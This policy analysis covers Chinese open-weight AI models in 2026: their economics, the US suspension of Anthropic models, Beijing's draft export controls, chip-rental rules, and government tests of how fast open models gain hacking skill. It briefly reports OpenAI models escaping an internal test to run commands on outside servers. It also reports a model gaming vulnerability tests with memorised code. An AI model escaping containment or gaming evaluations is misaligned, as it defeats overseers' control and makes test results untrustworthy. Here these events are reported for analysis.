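Low prices explain much of the difference between use and income. According to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026), a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5 per cent, so it would earn 17 cents on the DeepSeek tokens and $2.50 on the Claude tokens. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that the company's income per token fell by about 60 per cent as customers moved to cheaper models.

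Moonshot is trying to collect more of what other companies earn from its models. It was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from hosting Kimi, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A Wallstreetcn headline put Moonshot's demand at 30 per cent of what the cloud companies make from selling access.

Investors expect much larger profits later. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in its latest funding round. Open release has therefore brought capital to China, but not much income yet.

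Some American critics describe the low prices as dumping, or selling below cost to ruin foreign competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that this strategy normally requires raising prices later, which is difficult after giving the product away. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert suggests that Chinese economic officials expect to profit later, as China has with cars and solar panels. But a maker of solar panels gets paid for every panel, whereas Moonshot's next model will have to compete with free copies of its last one. Few customers will pay for the new model unless it is much better.

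### Influence, and the Huawei analogy

The two House committee chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. A telephone company that buys Huawei equipment depends on Huawei for repairs and software updates for years, and engineers have to visit each site to replace the equipment. Replacing Kimi often takes only a software change and some testing.

Many customers are already used to switching. According to The Information, Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen but also uses OpenAI's newest models and models from several other providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models. Having made that switch, Lindy can probably leave DeepSeek too.

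Android is a better warning because Google gives away the operating system's basic code but controls the app store and other services that most phone users outside China expect. When American restrictions cut Huawei off from those services in 2019, it could still use the open code, but its new phones were much harder to sell abroad. Jin and colleagues describe how Huawei's open operating system, OpenHarmony, reduced the company's reliance on Android. A Chinese developer could gain power like Google's by giving away a model and keeping control of the tools, cloud services or updates that customers need. So far there is little sign of this. DeepSeek's new framework for building agents, for example, is open source and works with other companies' models.

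Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is a closer comparison. Linus Torvalds began writing it in Finland, but the Finnish government cannot withdraw it from anyone, and American companies have made fortunes from cloud services that run on it. Publishing a widely used model likewise gives China prestige and some influence over technical habits, but very little power to punish other countries.

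That influence is real but hard to measure. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies write about Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that companies leave Chinese models out of patents for legal and political reasons. Timing may also explain some of the difference. The United States normally publishes a patent application 18 months after filing, so many applications for inventions that use Chinese models from 2025 would not have appeared yet.

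Dependence on future versions is a more serious concern. A company can keep using Kimi K3 forever, but in two years it may need something better. It would then depend on Moonshot still publishing weights or on someone else offering a good alternative.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A closed model gives its home government power over foreign users, and the US government used that power in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order of 12 June applied even to the company's own foreign employees and led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order 19 days later,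 still without explaining it.

Foreign politicians reacted angrily. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to consider France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as well as Chinese open models. Z.ai used the news to promote GLM-5.2, telling customers that a few rules should not be able to take frontier AI away from them. Its shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day, though the new model itself may have been the main reason.

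Some looked for alternatives to China. The founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible, and Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Shamir thought the immediate harm to Europe was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and open models were only months behind.

The evidence that customers moved is suggestive but weak. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, an article from Nikkei Asia, reports that OpenRouter customers used 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 per cent more than from American models. But Chinese models had been gaining for months, and GLM-5.2 came out in the middle of June at about one-twentieth of Anthropic's latest prices. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency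 exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi that month. Its chief executive, who was discussing cost rather than the withdrawal, said that this and other changes had nearly halved its spending on AI. Anthropic's revenue in August also shows that customers did not leave en masse.

Still, the order showed that Washington can switch off a leading American model overnight, and foreign governments will remember that when they choose suppliers. Publishing weights removes this risk, whatever country they come from. A foreign hospital running OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own machines would not have lost access to it on 12 June. Chinese services can fail their customers too. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked enough computing power.

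### Security

A government can also use a closed model to reward allies with early access. Before releasing Mythos widely, Anthropic let selected institutions use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually gained access. The European Union gained access about two months after the first American organisations. Publishing a model's weights gives allies no head start, because rivals can download them on the same day.

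Open release has security benefits. Billions of devices need protection, and most of their owners will not pay $200 a month for a leading model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that cheap local models could detect fraudulent emails and suspicious activity on these devices. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published the automated cyber defence systems developed for one of its competitions so that anyone could use them.

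China gives the United States an unusual view of its technology by releasing models openly. American officials can download and test Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Worldwide release adds little to China's security, since its army and factories could use the same models if Chinese companies shared them only at home.

Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models, which nobody had published or stolen, had escaped from an internal test and run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

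### Domestic progress

Other developers often improve a published model. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 models adapted from them, using six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. In every size class, the best adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. The gains were largest for small models, which a university or start-up can afford to retrain.

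These results probably overstate the improvement. Suppose 200 adapted models are all as good as the original, but luck typically moves a score up or down by two points. The best of the 200 would score about five points higher than the original by chance alone. The data also end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in Chinese models.

The same study suggests that open models spread further in China than in America. Developers in both countries copied the projects for new models at similar rates just after release, but Chinese developers kept copying them for longer. This could help a country turn one company's model into many products. But the researchers again inferred each developer's country from the time of day, which is unreliable. They also found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively, so a country can gain from openness without publishing anything itself.

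Research papers spread ideas even when a model's weights are not released. Interconnects traces the attention method in Kimi K3 to a line of work that includes Gated DeltaNet, published in late 2024. By mid-2026, Ai2, Alibaba and Nvidia were all using designs from the same broad family. Moonshot says its changes made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than K2 at turning computing power into ability. An American laboratory could learn from those changes even if Moonshot had published the method but not K3's weights.

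### Dean Ball's objection

Ball, who now works for OpenAI, thinks open models will slow AI down. In a post of 17 July 2026 (reproduced in onusoz, 2026), he argued that they discourage companies from spending on data centres and chips. If no company can profit from making models, he expects the state to end up providing them as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". He recalled start-ups lobbying the White House for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could train models at public expense and give them away.

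An invented example shows how the first step could work. A laboratory spends $10 billion on a model that will be useful for a year. The model takes in $1 billion a month until a free model catches up, and $200 million a month after that. If the laboratory keeps its lead for the whole year, it takes in $12 billion and makes a $2 billion profit. If the lead lasts only three months, it takes in $4.8 billion and loses $5.2 billion. It needs a lead of nine and a half months to break even, which is longer than most recent estimates of how long free models take to catch up.

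The International Center for Law & Economics says Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are valuable and that free models will destroy the investment frontier models need. But a frontier model can be very valuable to its users and still lose money for its developer, as in the example. The Center argues more convincingly that customers who need the best model will keep paying for it. Anthropic's sales suggest that many do, so income falls less sharply in practice than in the example.

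Investment has not fallen either. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, the year of R1, and would spend more than $400 billion in 2026. China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion in 2025, though another estimate for China as a whole was $98 billion. Open models have not stopped American spending from growing, though it might have grown faster without competition from free models. Axios raised the possibility that Chinese companies could still turn America's best models into expensive niche products.

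Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will reduce the leading laboratories' profits and slow their spending somewhat. He considers this good for society because more businesses can adapt AI to their own needs and control over it will be less concentrated in a few companies. The two mainly disagree about whether slower progress at the frontier is a loss.

The prediction of state control is less convincing. Linux is a public good that private companies help pay for. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can improve Linux a little at a time, while a large model needs a lot of money up front. But Nvidia and Amazon have shown that companies that profit from chips or cloud services will pay for open models too. Governments would have to take over only if such companies stopped funding open models and customers also refused to pay for closed ones.

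### Why a leader and a follower can reach different answers

Ball himself says that few people would pay for a Chinese model that is behind the best American ones, so its developer gives up little by publishing its weights. If publishing its best model cost each company a tenth of its sales, Anthropic would lose about $6.5 billion a year and Moonshot, at its June sales rate, about $30 million. Moonshot would also gain users and access to others' computing power, which Anthropic needs much less. Lambert adds that catching up costs less than inventing the next advance, so a follower has less spending to recover.

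The same reasoning applies to security. An open model from a leader could give rivals abilities they lack, while one from a follower adds little to what they already have. Lambert therefore wants the best models to remain closed and American, with open ones several months behind. The United States can produce both kinds because its companies include leaders such as Anthropic and followers such as Amazon.

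China's position could change. As Moonshot's sales grow, it has more to lose each time it publishes a model, which may be why it now wants a share of what American hosts earn. If a Chinese company took the lead and still published its weights, it would be giving the American government and American companies the best model in the world.

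## Will Chinese developers keep releasing their best weights?

Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of their best models in early December 2026, although several now delay making them available for download or limit how large companies may use them. They could stop if Beijing forbids it, if they expect to earn more from closed models, or if a chip shortage leaves them with nothing competitive to publish. The evidence so far suggests that releases will become slower and more restricted but will continue.

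### Beijing's talks with the companies

In the month before 8 July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the meetings, said the limits could cover open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Two of the sources thought the limits might apply only to future models.

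Chinese officials feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. They had also begun to treat AI companies as assets to keep in China. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.

In May a group of Chinese legal experts suggested a system of limits. A company would only have to notify the government before publishing a basic open-source tool. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released to the public. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, so the idea had some standing, but it was not government policy.

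Releases continued after the talks. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Alibaba and Z.ai, which had both attended the meetings, published their largest models soon afterwards.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Officials had started drafting the proposal in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The summer meetings were probably part of that work.

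EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists China's draft criteria for restricting large-model technology, which include training with 10²⁶ operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten for performance, use or efficiency. The Biden administration used the same 10²⁶ figure in its own export rule. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, as Chan (2026) noted in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek's much smaller V4.1-Flash might still qualify on use, since it handled nearly a third of OpenRouter's traffic in one November week, but the draft does not specify which rankings count.

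A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology, but the ministry would grant one automatically for open-source release. A spokesperson told Xinhua that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had reported. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. The controls would not cover foreign customers who use a model through an API or app.

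Automatic licences would not cover banned technologies, which include models trained on the state's most sensitive data, agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI that generates and alters malicious code. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted but not banned. A strong general coding model can do some of both. Whether Moonshot may publish a later Kimi model could depend on when such a model counts as a malware tool, which the spokesperson did not explain.

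Companies already have to register some exports while the ministries finish the list. An announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, requires them to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value, which is hard to do for a file that anyone in the world can download. Still, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers recent models and some forthcoming ones, and includes open release, the financial news agency 财联社 reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). One start-up founder told the agency that smaller companies had been holding back abroad because they had to guess what the government would allow.

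Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test of Beijing's intentions. Moonshot AI puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, well above the proposed limit, and published its weights less than three weeks after the draft came out. Officials could have blocked the release during the consultation but did not.

The draft would still make it easier for Beijing to change its mind later. Once publishing a large model requires a licence, officials can stop a release by ending the automatic approval. The rules also favour APIs, which need no licence. Closed models let companies sell access abroad while keeping research and intellectual property in China, an arrangement Beijing seems to prefer, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters.

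### Which risks could change officials' minds?

Webster doubts the prediction of some foreign observers that the Communist Party will act against open models once they help dissidents organise. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several identity checks and use platforms the state monitors. Chinese models also have political restrictions built into their weights, and the hardware to run the largest ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Webster argues that discontent strong enough to overwhelm state repression would threaten the Party with or without AI.

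Perplexity's R1 1776 showed that outsiders can remove most of the political restrictions, and small models can run on a laptop. Webster's argument still holds, because a dissident with an uncensored model has to spread its output on monitored platforms.

Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. They had not been enough to change policy by August, when Chinese models were still well behind the best American ones at hacking. The ministry's explanation of the October draft supports Webster's view. One reason it gave was the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

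However, an export ban would be a clumsy response to such an attack. Suppose criminals used a downloaded Kimi model to shut down a hospital in Chengdu. If they were in China, a ban on sending weights abroad would not have stopped them, and Beijing would have to end publication at home too. If they were abroad, they would still have the model they had downloaded, and a ban would only keep them from getting later ones. Officials might still impose a ban after a serious attack because they would need to show that they were responding.

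*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. This can reduce the risk without closing the model, and other developers could do the same if Beijing pressed them. Their open models would then be deliberately weaker in one area, though someone with enough skill and money could train the missing ability back in.

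### What the laboratories published in 2026

| Developer | Model and launch | Weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April | Published | – |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, October version | Published | MIT licence |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July | 27 July, within two weeks of launch | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue must negotiate |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | 4 November | Less hacking data |
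| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, 3 August | Promised for the following week, since published | Custom licence; hosted version has extra features |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June | Published | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | After two weeks of safety evaluation | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review |
| MiniMax | M3 | Published | Revenue limit and forbidden uses |

Alibaba became more open during the year. It had sold access to earlier flagships such as Qwen3-Max without publishing their weights, but it then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, though without some features of the hosted version. ByteDance, which makes the popular Doubao chatbot, publishes some models and keeps others closed.

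Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, so customers could use the model during the two weeks of safety testing. Such a pause lets a developer find a serious problem while it can still change the model or cancel the release of the weights. During the pause, the developer is also the only host that can sell the model. Moonshot's 12-day wait with K3.1 Pro had the same commercial benefit.

Such delays add little to the gap between open and closed models. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and 12 of those days were due to the wait. If Moonshot had waited six months, the weights would have been more than seven months behind. The model would still have been open, but companies that need near-frontier performance would have had much less reason to download it.

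### Would companies earn more by stopping?

Chinese laboratories are under growing pressure to make money. DeepSeek, formerly funded by its founder's hedge fund, raised its prices in August and has been seeking outside investment. MiniMax and Z.ai are already publicly traded, and Moonshot has applied to list its shares. Investors may ask why these companies give away their most valuable product. Yet Z.ai released the weights of both its 2026 flagship models after it went public, so a listing does not by itself stop a company from releasing its best models openly.

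The companies have other ways to raise revenue. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, less than for K3 but two and a half times its price for K2.6. Willison notes that the new price matches GPT-6.1 Sol's and is half Claude Opus 5.5's, so Moonshot no longer relies on being far cheaper than every American company. It also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster, at twice the price. Customers may pay for that speed even though the weights are free.

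DeepSeek has less control over its prices because the MIT licence lets any host run V4.1-Flash and undercut it. A large price rise would send customers elsewhere. Licences like Kimi K3's solve this problem for developers by making big hosts negotiate with them, but hosted access may become more expensive because fewer companies will compete to provide it.

A developer could earn far more by closing its model. In the earlier example, it made a profit of $3 per million tokens on a closed model priced at $5, and only 20 cents on an open one. At those rates, closing the model would be more profitable even if the developer lost nine-tenths of its sales. But few customers will pay $5 if a competitor publishes an equally good model that any host can sell for $2.20.

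One strong open competitor can therefore keep the others open. Baidu gave up its closed strategy in 2025 after other companies' free models had become popular. MiniMax has promised to keep publishing, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have done so in the past few months. A company is most tempted to close when its model is clearly ahead of its competitors' models. Moonshot was in that position in November and released the weights of K3.1 Pro anyway, which is good evidence that it still values the users and attention that free weights bring.

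This pressure would disappear if all the main Chinese companies stopped releasing their best weights at the same time. An order from Beijing could make them do so, and some companies might quietly welcome it because they would no longer have to fear losing customers to a free Chinese model. American open models such as Ergo would still compete with them, but would be a few months behind.

### The American rule on rented chips

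Chinese laboratories have got around the shortage of advanced chips partly by renting them abroad. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms access to such chips. In November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a new rule. Its export control agency, BIS (2026), said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

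The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. A Chinese laboratory therefore cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day wait, but the law firm wrote after the government published the rule and is more likely to be right.

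Beijing's draft could also make it harder to rent foreign servers. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad would count as an export. If so, the laboratories may need permission from both governments to use those servers.

Losing chips could give a laboratory a reason to release its weights. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory rents 20,000 chips, trains its next model on 15,000 of them for three months, and uses the rest to serve customers. Then it loses 8,000. If it keeps serving the same customers, it has 7,000 chips left for training, and the same run takes more than six months. If it publishes its current model's weights and leaves the serving to other hosts, it can train on all 12,000 remaining chips and finish in under four months. It gives up its API income but falls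 much less far behind.

A chip shortage may therefore make laboratories more willing to publish weights, but the weights would be less valuable. The Information has reported that Chinese laboratories face a "dire future". K3.1 Pro, which briefly ranked second in the world on one index, shows that they were not in serious trouble by October. Moonshot finished that model before the new rule appeared, however, so it is not evidence of the rule's effect. The first useful evidence will be the models that Chinese companies train in 2027. Predictions that chip controls would soon leave China behind have been wrong since R1, but Chinese laboratories made much of their progress while they could still rent chips abroad.

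### Signs of a change

A few quiet months would prove little, since a similar lull came before K3.1 Pro. Other events would be more informative.

| Sign | Likely cause | Would openness have ended? |
|---|---|---|
| The final export list drops automatic licences for open release | Beijing | Not yet, but officials could stop any large model |
| Officials refuse to register a model, and its weights never appear | Beijing | Yes, for models like it |
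| A flagship stays available only by API for months, with no date for its weights | Business decision, or an unannounced order | Yes, for that company |
| Several companies publish small models but keep their largest ones closed | Business decision or Beijing | Yes, at the frontier |
| DeepSeek replaces MIT with a licence that charges large hosts | Business decision | No, but hosting would cost more |
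| Weights arrive three to six months after the API | Safety testing or business decision | No, but release would be slower |
| Both the API models and the weights fall further behind American models | Lack of chips | No, but the weights would matter less |

The lag in open weights is not enough on its own to tell these causes apart. If the models Moonshot offers through its API stay close to the American frontier while its downloadable models fall behind, the company or the government has chosen to hold the weights back. If both fall behind, limited access to chips is the more likely explanation, and allowing more open releases would not restore China's position.

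At least one of these laboratories will probably release the weights of another model close to the frontier in the first half of 2027. MiniMax has already registered models it has yet to release, and any other laboratory that closes its best model risks losing customers to those that stay open. A serious cyberattack involving a Chinese open model is the event most likely to prevent such a release, because it could lead Beijing to stop every laboratory from releasing weights.

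## How soon do dangerous abilities reach open models, and can Washington and Beijing agree to limit them?

Researchers have measured hacking better than any other dangerous ability. In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so defenders have about that long to repair their software before anyone can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not announced any limit on publishing weights.

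### Measuring the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and web security. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight would suit someone with ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

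UK AISI also uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Together, the two tests indicate a lag of four to seven months. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

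The American testing body, CAISI (2026), reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though GLM-5.2's overall ability only matched that of the older GPT-5.2.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. On a separate test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious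 kind of attack, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average.

The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. The institutes also switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers cannot do that with a closed model, but anyone who downloads K3 can remove its safeguards.

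Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, was stronger again. The security company Irregular set it 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once. No open model had done better in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which is eight months older than GLM-5.3.

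Irregular also found a problem with a common kind of test, in which a model looks for flaws that researchers have planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 drew on code memorised in training. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model finds new flaws. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this may distort comparisons between open and closed models less than it distorts the scores themselves.

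| Open model | Evidence | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Government tests | About 4 months | NIST, cited by AsiaOne |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of several hacking tests | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

### How much time do defenders have?

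UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should catch up with them between August and November 2026.

GLM-5.3, whose weights came out around the end of August, is a good test of this forecast. Anthropic reported that it built working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. By that measure, an open model had nearly caught up with Mythos in less than five months. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

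Epoch AI disagrees, estimating in October that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Epoch AI is right, open models would have reached the April level only in October or November. The strongest candidate in those months was Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot had deliberately cut its hacking data.

Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's figures cover one skill and Epoch AI combines several tests. GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good as Mythos at attacking a single program but much worse at a long operation against a whole network. Irregular's results fit this explanation. The forecast of August to November has therefore been fairly accurate, with some skills arriving at the start of that period and others towards the end or later.

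Many defenders had less time than these dates suggest. The European Union, for example, waited two months for access to Mythos, which left it two to five months instead of four to seven.

Repairing a flaw also takes time, and an open model can reduce how long a software company can safely take. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If a company publishes a fix but takes weeks to deliver it to users, attackers may now have time to exploit the flaw.

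Low prices also let attackers make more attempts. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

UK AISI warns against applying its figures to other dangers. The lag in biology, for instance, could be longer or shorter. A lag of a few months would also help less there, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

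### The attacks on South Korean banks

About a month after GLM-5.3's release, hackers broke into a series of South Korean financial institutions. They exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The stolen details included names, phone numbers and incomes.

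*Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) also reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell 3 per cent, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Such deposits rise and fall for many reasons, so the attacks may explain only part of the decline. However, fixed-term deposits also fell, after five months of growth.

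The banks' own reports confirm the breaches. There is also good evidence that the attacker used a DeepSeek model, but calling the attack "DeepSeek-powered" leaves out the other tools. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that automates security testing. The American security company CrowdStrike then reported that the attacker had used ARTEX and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and two American products, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

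It is unclear whether the attack depended on open weights, because the attacker could have used DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own APIs instead of running the weights privately. The American products on the list also suggest that keeping a model's weights private does not stop every criminal from using it.

The case also does not prove that AI gave the attacker abilities they didn't already have. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now makes it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". That may be true in general, but nobody had publicly identified this attacker when Lee spoke, so their skill level was unknown. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike believed the hacker spoke Chinese and probably wanted money, but did not accuse the Chinese government.

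### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

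Formal talks resumed in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On 26 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

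The White House announced the same two steps but called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither passage mentions open weights. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

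On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list this subject. A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

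Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

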